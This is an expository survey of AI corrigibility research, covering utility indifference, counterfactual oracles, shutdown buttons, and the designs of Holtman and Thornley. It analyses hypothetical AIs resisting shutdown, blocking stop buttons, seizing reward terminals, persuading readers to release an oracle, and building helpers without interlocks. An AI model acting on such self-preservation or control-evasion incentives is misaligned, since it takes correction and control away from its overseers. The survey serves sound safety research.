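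Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) makes this into a general problem. Suppose an agent started out thinking it equally likely that it would live on Earth or in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on the evidence in the usual way. The agent finds itself on Earth. If the lizards' reward is large enough, the agent refuses to pay Omega because of it, though it knows the lizards don't exist. The possibility of Lizard World influences its action in the same way that the possibility of heads does in Nesov's problem. An agent that has to learn about an unfamiliar world must start by taking many strange possibilities seriously, and it may keep acting on some of them forever, even after learning that they are false.

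Demski also imagines Omega returning every week to ask for another $100 because of the same toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week instead. The arithmetic is the same each week, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski expects many people who would pay in the first week to feel foolish by the hundredth.

One remedy is for the agent to take all evidence into account, but after a delay. Suppose it always chooses by the beliefs it held a year earlier. It would pay Omega $5,200 over a year and then stop. It would still pay if Omega tossed a new coin today. Demski does not fully endorse this rule, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer a delay of a year to one of a week or a century. The rule also gives the agent a reason to rewrite itself before the toss so that it never stops paying. Demski answers that nobody has proved that an updateless agent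 wouldn't rewrite itself too.

An imagined critic in Demski's essay says that an agent must trust the beliefs it started with. Demski replies with the example of an AI whose designers have narrowed those beliefs down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. The designers would want the AI to find out which candidate is right and drop the other, instead of giving both equal weight forever. Demski argues that people are in much the same position because they are still working out which starting beliefs to endorse. One reader, replying to *In defense of open-minded UDT*, is not bothered by the weekly payments and thinks that choosing the starting beliefs is a problem for philosophy and has little to do with learning.

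Soto doubts that any general rule could determine which evidence an agent should ignore. Ignoring evidence can protect an agent from exploitation. Suppose two drivers are heading straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver will swerve on seeing that the other won't, the other has a reason to keep going straight. A driver who keeps going straight whatever she sees can't be exploited in this way, but if both drivers do this, they crash. Whether a driver should react to what she sees therefore depends on what each expected of the other beforehand, and they may have expected different things.

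Yudkowsky objects in the comments on Soto's post that an updateless agent never has to avoid learning anything. It learns freely and responds to each discovery as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says the problem remains, because the past self had to decide how to respond before it knew much about the other driver.

Another commenter there thinks agents should ignore what they observe but use what they calculate. Such an agent would pay Omega after a coin toss, but not after working out a digit of pi. The commenter accepts that the agent would lose some money. If these games became common, the commenter adds, the agent could make a binding arrangement before doing the calculation. Soto replies that the agent would have to choose the arrangement before it had thought much about anything, so it might choose a bad one.

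## Caring only about worlds where the premise holds: Armstrong's designs

An updateless agent pays Omega for the sake of an outcome that once had an even chance of happening. In 2015 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, posed the puzzle of how to make an AI act for the sake of an outcome that was never remotely likely. A designer has to build an AI that behaves as if some event were almost certain, although the designer correctly believes it is almost impossible. Lying to the AI would not work, because it is much cleverer than the designer and knows everything the designer knows. The AI also has to react sensibly when the event fails to happen.

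Armstrong's solution changes the AI's goals and leaves its beliefs true. He called this method a "false thermodynamic miracle", after an event in his main example.

### A constant for every other world

Call the near-impossible event *m*, for miracle. The designer takes an ordinary utility function *u* and replaces its value with a fixed number *c* in every world where *m* does not happen. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

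EU(*a*) = P(*m*) × E[*u* | *m*, *a*] + (1 − P(*m*)) × *c*,

where E[*u* | *m*, *a*] is the average of *u* over the worlds in which the miracle happens and the AI takes *a*. The second term is the same whatever the AI does. Subtracting the value of another action *b* therefore gives

EU(*a*) − EU(*b*) = P(*m*) × (E[*u* | *m*, *a*] − E[*u* | *m*, *b*]).

The probability of the miracle changes the size of the difference but never reverses it. So the best action is the one that would be best if the miracle were certain, whether its real chance is one in a million or one in 10^50. The builder who valued every outcome at 0 unless his costs reached 120,000 was using this method, with *c* = 0.

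As in his case, P(*m*) has to be above zero. The AI must also be unable to change it. Suppose *c* is 0, and the AI can choose between a plan worth 10 if the miracle happens and a plan worth 6 that also doubles the miracle's chance. The second plan scores higher, because twice 6 is more than 10, so the AI tries to make the miracle happen. If *c* were higher than any value *u* could take, the AI would try to prevent the miracle.

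Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a general version of this result in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) and call the behaviour "effective disbelief". They call an event that meets the second condition "unriggable", meaning that at every point its probability is the same whatever the agent plans to do next.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a robot at a concert hall that hands out wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink. Later it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for serving anyone else. It also loses a point if it asks for identification. Staff check one guest in a hundred, and the robot loses a point for each wrong wristband they correct. A third of the guests who look underage are adults. Giving a wristband to someone who looks underage is therefore worth about 0.99 to the robot and refusing is worth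 0, so it gives one to everybody. Armstrong and O'Rourke then fix its reward at zero whenever nobody checks the guest. The robot still knows that checks are rare, but now only checked guests can affect its reward. Among them, giving a wristband to someone who looks underage is worth −1/3 on average, so it refuses.

### The ON signal

In Armstrong's main example, a signal travels along a wire through a noisy gas. It almost always arrives intact, but in a very rare coincidence, the thermodynamic miracle, the gas molecules move in a way that erases the signal and replaces it with a random one.

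The wire leads to a second AI, which switches on only if it receives a particular string of 100 binary digits, the ON code. If it receives any other string, it erases itself. The designers send the ON code. The first AI knows that the code will almost certainly arrive, but its utility can vary only in worlds where a miracle overwrites the signal. In those worlds, the molecules have replaced the code with 100 random digits, which match it with a probability of 2^(−100), or about one in 10^30. The first AI therefore plans as if the second will almost certainly never start.

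Then the code arrives, as the first AI expected. The only miracle consistent with this is that the molecules erased the ON code and by chance wrote it again. In those worlds the second AI is running, so the first AI correctly starts to act as if the second is running. The miracle is "false" because the first AI behaves as if an identical signal had replaced the original, when the original went through.

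The AI can foresee this, so it expects to undo its own preparations. Suppose it could build a warehouse today. Under the original utility function, the warehouse is worth 10 if the second AI never starts and −5 if it does, because the first AI would then have to pull it down. Not building is worth 0. An ordinary maximiser expects the second AI to start, so it does not build.

Armstrong's AI builds the warehouse, even though it will almost certainly pull it down later. In nearly all the worlds where it pulls the warehouse down, there was no miracle, so its utility is *c* whatever it does. If a miracle has probability ε, the worlds with a miracle where the AI pulls the warehouse down have a total probability of ε × 2^(−100), and those where it keeps the warehouse have ε × (1 − 2^(−100)). Given a miracle, building is therefore worth almost exactly 10. In the actual world, the AI builds the warehouse,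 pulls it down and ends up 5 worse off by the original measure.

### What counts as a miracle

Armstrong raised the problem of defining the miracle and making sure that the AI cannot affect it. The definition has to specify a place and a time. If it covered any disturbance on the wire, a stray change to a digit sent after the code would count as a miracle. The ON code would arrive intact in those worlds, and they would be far more probable than the worlds Armstrong had in mind, because molecules are much more likely to alter one digit than a hundred. The AI would then plan as if the second AI were going to start.

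The event must also stay uncertain to a very clever AI. In *Utility indifference*, an earlier paper on a related method, Armstrong (2010) recommended a quantum measurement over an ordinary coin toss. An AI might predict how a coin will land, and the outcome it was supposed to plan on could then have probability zero.

The worlds the AI cares about include people, so Armstrong warns designers to consider how people would react if the miracle really happened. If the second AI failed to start, engineers might install a replacement within the hour. The first AI would foresee this and plan for a second AI that starts late, although the designers wanted it to plan as if there would be no second AI.

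Armstrong also sketched a version that needs no miracle. Omega, the perfect predictor, works out what probability the AI gives to each of the 2^100 possible strings, and sends the one the AI thinks least likely. If there is a tie, it sends the first in numerical order. The AI apparently has to give every string the same probability, because raising its estimate for one string makes Omega less likely to send it. All the strings then tie, so an onlooker can be sure that Omega will send a hundred zeros, but the AI cannot. Armstrong trusted this version less, since the AI might not spread its probabilities exactly evenly, or might find a way round the computational restrictions.

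### The world that does not count

An AI of this kind ignores the effects of its actions in what is almost certainly the actual world. Suppose the second AI will run a factory press, and an engineer could save a minute by reaching into the press just as the ON code is due. The first AI knows that the press will almost certainly start and injure her, but in the worlds where it starts, the AI's utility is *c* whether she is hurt or not. In the worlds the AI cares about, the chance of the press starting is about one in 10^30. So it tells her to go ahead, unless it rates her injury as about 10^30 times worse than losing a minute. The designers wanted the premise to govern how the first AI prepares for the second, but it also governs how the first AI treats the engineer.

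Most decisions carry no such danger. A world with a miracle is the same as the actual one until the miracle happens, and afterwards it differs only in what the signal affects. Watering a field makes the crops grow in both worlds, so the AI has the usual reason to do it. Its choices go wrong only where their results depend on whether the ON code arrives. Once the code has arrived, the worlds that count look like the actual world again. Designers could limit the damage by making the wait short and letting little depend on the second AI. But they would have to anticipate what depends on it, which is hard when the AI is supposed to be much cleverer than they are.

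Bets on the signal are an obvious danger. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare an agent that is certain a coin will land tails with one whose reward is fixed whenever the coin lands heads. Both will bet on tails at any odds, the first because it expects to win and the second because losing would not change its reward. Suppose a businesswoman offers to pay Armstrong's AI one dollar if the ON code fails to arrive, and the AI must pay her a million dollars if it does. If the AI values each dollar equally, it accepts, and almost certainly loses the million. It also has a reason to seek out people who will offer it such bets. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues raised this objection to Armstrong's earlier work, writing that it leads agents to act as if they had incorrect beliefs and take bad gambles.

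Like the builder's bets on his costs, the AI's bets on the signal do not reveal its beliefs. Its bets on tomorrow's weather would still reveal them, because the miracle does not affect the weather. Asking the AI about the signal may not reveal what it believes, because answering is an action, and the AI will choose the answer that works best in worlds where a miracle happens.

### A watcher that the AI disregards

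In *AI caught by a module that counterfactually doesn't exist*, Armstrong uses the method to expose a hostile AI. Suppose designers think their AI is benevolent but are not sure. They are fairly confident that a benevolent AI would keep the world's stock markets working and that a hostile one would not bother. If they just required the AI to keep the markets working, a hostile AI would do all the harm it had planned and also set up something that technically counted as stock markets.

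Armstrong instead adds a module that uses the AI's own predictive ability to work out what would happen if the module did not exist. If the prediction is that the markets would stop working, the module switches the AI off. The designers also adjust the AI's utility so that it plans as if the module will have no effect. A hostile AI may know all about the module, but it has no reason to deceive it, and so reveals its hostility.

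This works only as a final test. If the designers adjust an AI that fails and test it again, or search through many candidates until one passes, they are selecting for AIs that keep stock markets running, and plenty of hostile AIs might do that. The test also assumes that the AI has a utility function that the designers can find and edit, though Armstrong emphasises in his 2010 paper that they need not understand it.

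### The counterfactual oracle

An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, can still cause harm through its answers. If its reward depends on accuracy, it may choose a forecast that comes true because people believe it. A very clever oracle might word an answer to persuade its readers to release it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke remove the motive for both by rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer.

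The oracle first writes an answer. A random event then erases the answer with some small probability. If the answer survives, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read it. If the event erases the answer, nobody ever sees it, but an automatic system keeps a record, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. For a quantity *F* and an answer *o*, the reward after an erasure can be −(*F* − *o*)², which is highest on average when *o* is the expected value of *F*. The oracle's best answer is therefore

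*o* = E[*F* | the answer is erased].

The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. This is the miracle design with an erasure as the miracle and *c* = 0, except that erasures must sometimes happen for the oracle to learn from its rewards.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If the forecast was erased before anyone saw it, the profits ran from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If it was published, a company made 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if its published forecast was 6. During training, the error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but the error on published ones did not. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been right for this company, since 70 per cent of 6 plus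 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5, but the forecast would have caused much of the profit.

Whether the remaining error matters depends on what people want to know. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants a prediction that people can act on to stop it from coming true. But an investor who wants to know what a company will earn once people have read the forecast gets the wrong number. The oracle also ignores any harm its readers might do, so it has no reason to withhold an accurate forecast of a bank's losses, even if the forecast would start a run on the bank.

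Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if, after an erasure, someone tries the treatment so that the automatic system can score the answer. That system must also be secure against manipulation. After an erasure, people must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which they had read the second oracle's answer.

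*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) later represented the design as two linked copies of the world. In one copy, nobody reads the oracle's answer. The oracle's reward depends only on that copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the other. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* presents a version in which erasures happen only in the planning model, so the designer changes that model instead of the utilities.

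### Utility indifference and the shutdown button

Both designs grew out of Armstrong's 2010 paper, which imagines attaching explosives to an AI that may be disloyal and giving a person the detonator. An AI that intended to turn against people would first take control of the detonator. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would probably not bother, and the person could still stop it.

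A designer who does not know what the AI wants cannot set those two values equal by hand, so Armstrong uses the AI's expectations. Let *X* be a random event that sets off the explosives. For each world where *X* happens, he takes the old utility, subtracts the average for such worlds, and adds the average for worlds with the same history where *X* does not happen. If the AI expects 100 when *X* does not happen and 0 when it does, the utility of every world with an explosion rises by 100. The AI then expects 100 either way, and plans as if the explosives will not go off. A design like this, in which the agent gains nothing from influencing a chosen event, is called utility indifference.

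Soares and colleagues studied a variant for an AI with a shutdown button. They were looking for "corrigible" agents, which cooperate when their creators try to correct them. Suppose the AI has one utility function, *U*_N, for normal work and another, *U*_S, that rewards shutting down once someone has pressed the button. If shutting down pays too little, the AI will try to prevent the press. If it pays too much, the AI will try to bring the press about, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues therefore define its utility after a press as

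*U*_S + E[*U*_N | no press, *a*] − E[*U*_S | press, *a*],

where *a* is what the AI did beforehand. On average the two *U*_S terms cancel, so an action is worth E[*U*_N | no press, *a*] whether or not anyone presses the button. The AI will not give up any *U*_N to change the chance of a press. If a press comes, it shuts down, because the correction does not depend on what it does next.

But until then it plans as if nobody will ever press the button, and Soares and colleagues show that this has bad consequences. Suppose the AI is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. It will not accept any inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button, however dangerous they would be if they kept running. This is because making a shutdown worse lowers E[*U*_S | press, *a*], and the formula compensates the AI for the full loss.

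The other problem involves a coin toss that gives the AI 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5. The AI could instead build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Given that nothing presses the button, the coin must then have landed heads, so building the arm is worth 10. The AI therefore builds the arm, as though this could make the coin land heads. Similarly, it could buy a lottery ticket and arrange for the button to be pressed unless the ticket wins.

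The coin trick works because the AI can influence the event that it assumes won't happen. In Armstrong's designs, the corresponding event is random and the AI can't influence it, so it can't make the molecules in a wire misbehave only when a coin lands heads. Soares and colleagues also say that his version avoids the problem with the machinery. Arbital's *Utility indifference* disagrees. It attributes to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein an argument that the 2010 proposal has this problem because its correction puts a minus sign in front of a utility function. Arbital describes the proposal without its random event, which may explain the disagreement.

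Armstrong expected an AI that can rewrite itself to keep its indifference unless it had some outside reason to drop it, such as another agent's threat to destroy AIs built this way, but he did not claim to have shown this. In their later paper on indifference, Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent with one such correction would neither gain nor lose by deleting it.

### Attempts at repair

Armstrong and Laurent Orseau later studied whether people could interrupt simpler learning agents without teaching them to avoid interruption. As Arbital explains, an agent that uses Q-learning, a standard training method, judges a situation by the best action available there, so an interruption does not lower its estimate of the situation. Sarsa, a similar method, learns from what the agent did next, so it can teach an agent to avoid places where people interrupt it. A small change to the method prevents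 this. Arbital objects that these agents are easy to interrupt because they do not understand what an interruption is, and that a more capable AI would understand it.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) takes almost the opposite approach to indifference by giving the AI the goal of being shut down. Soares and colleagues worry that such an AI would manipulate people into pressing the button, but the paper argues that this problem is less serious than they suggest. A commenter on Arbital's page criticises indifference for treating symptoms, and would prefer an AI that accepts correction out of something like intellectual humility.

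Others kept the button and changed how the AI reasons about it. One proposal gives the two utility functions fixed weights, such as 75 per cent for normal work and 25 per cent for shutdown, however likely the button is to be pressed. In an example on Arbital, this AI learns that an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. It arranges to press the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then misses in every world where the button isn't pressed, and those worlds keep their 75 per cent weight, so the AI behaves as though it had made the asteroid likely to miss.

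Soares and colleagues suggested that the AI might avoid such tricks by considering what a press of the button would cause rather than what it would be evidence of. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor worked out a proposal along these lines. While planning, the AI treats the button press as unconnected to its causes, as causal decision theory does with an action, so tying the button to the asteroid achieves nothing. But the button is connected to other events, and according to Arbital, an AI that ignores those connections might give the actual world a probability at or near zero.

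## Planning in a world without a stop button: Holtman's design

Armstrong's designs change what an AI values but leave its model of the world accurate. Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) instead describes agents that have ordinary goals, such as making paperclips, but plan in a model of the world that their designer has deliberately made inaccurate. An agent works out which action would have the best results in that model, then performs the same action in the real world. Holtman calls this counterfactual planning, and one of his main uses for it is an emergency stop button that the agent has no direct reason to block.

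Holtman expects any goal that people write for a very capable machine to be slightly wrong, so he thinks they will need a way to stop the machine and correct it.

### The learning world and the planning world

Holtman describes each agent with a pair of diagrams. One shows the learning world, where the agent really acts. At every step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and records the result. Let S(*s*′, *s*, *a*) be the true probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The agent doesn't know S, so its learning system uses the record to build a predictor, L, that approximates S. L only has to be accurate enough to pass the designer's test.

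The planning world exists only inside the agent's computer. It starts from the current state of the surroundings, uses L to project what each action would lead to, and scores the results with a reward function, R. Call the policy that collects the most reward there on average π\*. An agent definition then links the two worlds by specifying what the agent does in the learning world. For an ordinary agent, the definition is

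action taken in state *s* = π\*(*s*),

and the agent builds a new planning world at every step.

The designer makes a counterfactual planner by editing the planning world. Holtman introduces the idea with a game in which a player rolls a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. One can copy the diagram of this game, give the red die a six on every side, and calculate that the scores would run from 7 to 12, without believing that the real die has changed. Holtman uses his diagrams to specify how a machine should work, so a planning world that differs from reality is not a mistaken theory. The zero-probability puzzle does not arise, because the false premise has its own model.

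His simplest example is an agent that will act indefinitely but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, as if nothing after them mattered. It therefore never develops abilities that would be useful only later, which makes its behaviour easier for overseers to interpret. Mistakes in the part of its goal that concerns the distant future also do no immediate harm. Holtman adds that people could exploit the agent's short-sightedness if they had to fight it.

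### Ten steps and a button

Holtman's next agent has three safety interlocks, which stop it if somebody presses the button, if it has run for a certain time, or if the total reward it expects in its planning world rises above a ceiling. The ceiling is there in case the agent becomes powerful faster than people can react. In the learning world, the agent is either in "go" mode, where it follows π\*, or in "stop" mode, where it does nothing from then on. The planning world has no such modes, so the agent there carries on working even if someone presses the button.

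Suppose an agent will run for ten steps and earns 1 for each step it works. The probability that someone will press the button after step 3 is 0.5. The agent can block the button, but this takes one step.

| | Accurate model | Model in which the button has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5 | 10 |
| Block the button | 9 | 9 |

An agent that plans with the accurate model blocks the button. Holtman's agent compares 10 with 9, so it starts work without blocking the button. If someone presses the button after step 3, the agent stops because it is defined to do so. It earns 6.5 on average instead of the 9 it could have earned by blocking the button, and its owners give up that difference to be able to stop it.

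Stopping is part of the agent's own definition rather than something its environment does to it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) identifies the same feature in Orseau and Armstrong's interruptible learning agents and in a design by Langlois and Everitt.

### A goal that people can revise

Holtman's third agent has an input terminal through which people can replace its reward function while it runs, which lets them correct its goal more precisely than a stop button would. Suppose its owners want it to make people happy and begin by rewarding it for each person who smiles. If it starts handing out drugs that make people smile, the owners can change the function to count only smiling people who haven't taken the drugs.

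The terminal is dangerous if the agent plans accurately. In Holtman's example, the agent can spend a step either making 10 paperclips or typing in a new reward function that gives it 10^10000 at every later step, whatever happens. Making paperclips for two steps gives a reward of at most 20, so the agent types in the new function. Even if it has to fight people for the terminal and estimates only a 1 per cent chance of winning, the reward is large enough to justify the fight.

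In the counterfactual version, the planning world scores every future step with the current reward function, whatever anyone later enters at the terminal. The agent would therefore lose 10 paperclips by typing in the huge number, and gain nothing. When its owners do enter a new function, the agent builds its next planning world around that one and again plans as if the function will never change.

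### Why a clever agent would not remove its interlocks

A common objection is that an intelligent enough agent will eventually remove the interlocks because they get in the way of its goal. Holtman replies that this treats two agents as one. The agent that maximises R is in the planning world, where there are no interlocks to remove. The learning-world agent does have interlocks, but it takes the actions its definition specifies rather than maximising R. One could describe it as maximising a reward of 1 for each action that fits the definition, but one can describe any behaviour as rational in this way, so the description gives no reason to expect sabotage.

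More intelligence would give the agent a better predictor and better plans, but it would still be planning for a world in which the button does nothing. This reply is sound for any machine that fits the definition, but it doesn't settle whether people could build such a machine and keep it that way. Editing a planning world is straightforward only if the agent has one, and many learning agents learn how to act directly, without a model that a designer could change. Holtman thinks designers could adapt the interlocks to these agents quite easily, but he warns that training an agent to behave like a given counterfactual planner could take impractically long.

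### How it can still go wrong

The planning world still contains people who might press the button, even though the button has no effect there. Holtman imagines an agent that considers threatening to kill everyone unless they help it make paperclips. If L models people well, it will predict that they are more likely to give in when they can't reach the button, which gives the agent a reason to block it. The agent loses this reason if the people in its planning world always reach the button before it can block them. If it expects to get there first, its expected reward may rise so high that the ceiling stops it before it begins. If the ceiling doesn't stop it, Holtman accepts that the agent has become unsafe.

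The people in the planning world can also find out that their button doesn't work. Suppose in the invented case they press it after step 3, see no result, and pull out the cable that powers the machine's arms after step 5. Leaving the cable alone is now worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5, and spending a step on guarding it is worth 9. The agent therefore guards the cable in the real world too, where people had no plan to touch it, and they won't be able to pull it if the button ever jams. Holtman reports a similar effect in simulations of agents with an input terminal. The people in the planning world have no working terminal, so they end up attacking the agent, which changes the real agent's behavior in ways that are hard to foresee.

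If a designer can read and edit the planning world, one remedy is to give the people in it powerful weapons that real people lack, so that the agent expects to lose any fight. Holtman warns that this may make the agent with the terminal more dangerous. For that agent, he thinks it works better to do the opposite and delete some of the real people's weapons from the planning world, so that the agent doesn't expect them. The stop button is already one such hidden weapon.

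The agent's indifference is also limited to the signal the terminal sends, so the agent may still have a reason to use the terminal as scrap metal. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the paperclip factory and keeping a supply of metal closer to it. The computer that runs the agent is at risk too. If a sensor counts paperclips and sends the total to that computer, it may be easier for the agent to write a large number into the computer's memory than to make paperclips, and doing so could wreck the interlock software.

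To prevent this, Holtman proposes capping the reward for each step, fitting alarms around the computer, and penalising the agent if they go off. If the agent has a 99 per cent chance of getting past the alarms and the penalty is 200 times the most it could gain, the expected penalty is twice that gain, so the agent stays away. But a penalty this large gives the agent a reason to build defences around the alarms in case something else sets them off, and those defences could hurt bystanders.

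Other failures come from learning. L may be wrong in a way that makes a harmful action look harmless, or the agent may damage an interlock while trying a random action to see what it does. Holtman says no technique can provably reduce these risks to zero, and recommends using several independent safeguards.

He also warns that a predictor can fit the whole record while taking no account of what the agent does. This seems possible with the stop button. Once someone has pressed it, the agent does nothing, so the machine is idle in every record of a pressed button. L could learn from this that a machine with a pressed button stays idle whatever it tries to do. The planning world would then contain a working stop button, and the agent would again compare 6.5 with 9. As in the five-and-ten problem, a fact about the real agent would have gotten into the hypothesis. According to Holtman, a preference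 for simple predictors usually prevents such errors, especially if the agent has tried enough random actions, but a stopped agent doesn't try any.

The interlocks also don't extend to other machines the agent builds. An agent rewarded for making paperclips may build a helper, and it has no reason to give the helper a stop button, since a button is useless in the planning world. The ceiling on expected reward applies to the combined power of the agent and its helper, so it may stop the agent before the helper is finished. But if they pass the ceiling only after the helper has started work, the agent stops and the helper carries on. Holtman says this problem is unsolved.

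### An agent that never expects to stop

The design can also lead the agent to choose a worse plan even when everything works. Suppose the agent in the invented case can finish one item per step, or can make all ten as a batch worth 11 when complete and nothing before then. In its planning world nobody can interrupt it, so it compares 11 with 10 and starts the batch. In reality, someone stops it after step 3 half the time, so the batch is worth 5.5 on average, while working item by item is worth 6.5. The agent would also accept a bet at any odds that it will still be working at step 5.

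Lost work is a minor matter, but an agent that lifts steel beams may be holding one over a road when somebody presses the button. Holtman mentions that a more advanced design could, instead of doing nothing, follow a prepared shutdown routine, which might include lowering the beam. But the routine would have to start from wherever the agent was, and the agent chose that position without considering that it might have to stop there. Soares and colleagues found the same fault in the AI that would not accept any inconvenience to make its building machinery easy to stop.

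### Shutdown that can come but not be influenced

Later researchers have looked for ways to keep an agent from resisting shutdown without making it ignore the possibility. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) lists several rival designs. One makes the agent believe that shutdown is impossible, which turns the premise into a false belief that evidence could correct. Another trains the agent to act as if it could reject any shutdown request without penalty, but to accept such requests when people make them. This is close to Holtman's idea, since an agent that expects that it can refuse without penalty has no reason to use a step to block the button.

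In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Elliott Thornley (2025) changes the agent's preferences. He calls a possible life of the agent a trajectory, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. He wants agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he abbreviates to POST. Such an agent may prefer a ten-step life with more paperclips to a ten-step life with fewer, but it has no preference between any ten-step life and any three-step life.

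Thornley defines preferences by patterns of choice. An agent prefers one option to another if it always picks it, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. He compares his agent to someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always picks mint with chips over plain mint. Ordinary utilities can't represent this pattern, because pistachio would need the same utility as both mints even though one mint has a higher utility than the other. Thornley wants this pattern because an agent that valued a short life and a long life exactly equally would have a reason to resist shutdown if the long life became even slightly better. An agent with gaps in its preferences would not gain a reason to resist from any such improvement.

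Thornley argues that a competent agent in the real world never chooses directly between lengths, so having no preference between them won't make it choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Whatever it does, it might be shut down early or late, and it should give every length some probability, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero. So its options differ in how likely each length is and in how well things go at each length. Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as someone who likes every flavour on a prize wheel equally won't bribe the ice-cream seller to bias the wheel.

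In his example, an agent cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip now and has a 0.1 chance of surviving to make 2 more. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 0.9 chance of surviving to make 2. Allowing shutdown yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips on average and resisting yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an ordinary maximiser resists. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each possible lifespan. If its life is short, allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip and resisting gives 0. If its life is long, allowing shutdown gives 3 and resisting gives 2. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the agent always allows it.

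When one option is better at some lengths and worse at others, the agent needs a further rule. Thornley derives one that he calls Neutrality+. The agent picks the option *X* with the highest value of

Σ *u*(*X* | *l*),

where the sum runs over the possible lengths *l*, and *u*(*X* | *l*) is the expected utility of *X* if the agent's life has that length. The probabilities of the lengths have dropped out. Thornley writes that the agent acts roughly as a person might who was certain that nothing she did could change her chance of dying at any moment.

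In the invented case, the possible lengths are 3 and 10. Leaving the button alone and working item by item scores 3 + 10 = 13. Blocking the button scores 2 + 9 = 11, as long as there is a small chance that the block fails. Starting the batch scores 0 + 11 = 11. So, like Holtman's agent, this agent leaves the button alone, but it also avoids the batch because it takes the short life into account.

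It still plans with the wrong odds. In Thornley's example, the agent can earn its user $1 today, or $3 tomorrow if it is still running. It adds what each choice would earn with a shutdown before tomorrow to what it would earn without one. Taking the money today gives 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. This is sensible when the chance of a shutdown before tomorrow is 1 per cent, as Thornley assumes. But the sums would be the same if that chance were 90 per cent, and waiting would then earn 30 cents on average, compared with $1 today. Designers can train the agent to give more weight to gains under some shutdown times than under others, but they have to choose the weights without knowing the odds it will face.

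### Where Thornley's agent might resist

Thornley discusses several exceptions. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only stop button because that is the best site. He replies that the agent would not be trying to prevent shutdown, and that people can provide several ways of stopping it. The agent might also build other agents. It could easily copy itself, but the copies would share its neutrality about length. To make helpers without this neutrality, it would probably have to train them, with no guarantee that they would do what it wanted. Holtman's agent has no such protection if it copies its goal and leaves out the interlocks.

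A more awkward exception arises because how long the agent survives can be evidence about other things. Suppose the agent thinks that resisting shutdown and surviving would show it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips afterwards. Allowing shutdown then scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10, so it resists. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power. If that suggested 11 paperclips, the agent would choose the feeble attempt, which in his example raises its chance of survival only from 0.1 to 0.1001. This is reassuring as long as attempts that use few resources are also unlikely to succeed, but an email to the right person might use almost none and work. Thornley expects such cases to be rare, and adds that people can make them rarer by making resistance require more resources.

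An agent that doesn't mind when it is shut down may still clash with people for other reasons. If it wants metal for paperclips, it has a motive to stop people taking the metal back, and keeping them out of the warehouse where the metal is stored may also keep them from a shutdown switch inside. Thornley presents his proposal as a third line of defence, behind training agents to do what people want and training them to dislike resisting shutdown.

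### Coins in a grid

Thornley's condition is easier to train than to write into an agent by hand. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents to collect coins in small grids. In a typical grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown. If it first steps on a button that delays shutdown, it can reach a coin worth 4. The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier rounds, and its reward shrinks when it chooses a shutdown time it has chosen before.

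For each coin of value *c*, the reward is

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where *i* is the number of the round, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, *m* is the most it could collect at this length, and λ is a constant below 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in round 1. In round 2, a perfect long game pays 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, and a perfect short game pays 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.05. Since the agent can't remember which length is due, the best it can do is choose each half the time and then collect as much as that length allows.

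Cullen and colleagues trained larger agents and tested them on grids not used in training. They scored neutrality on a scale where 1 means an even split between the two lengths, and usefulness by the share of available coins an agent collected at the length it chose. Agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness. They scored 11 and 18 per cent higher for usefulness than agents trained in the normal way, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from fitting the training grids too closely. A language model that picked from five written courses of action scored 0.96 for neutrality and 1.0 for usefulness.

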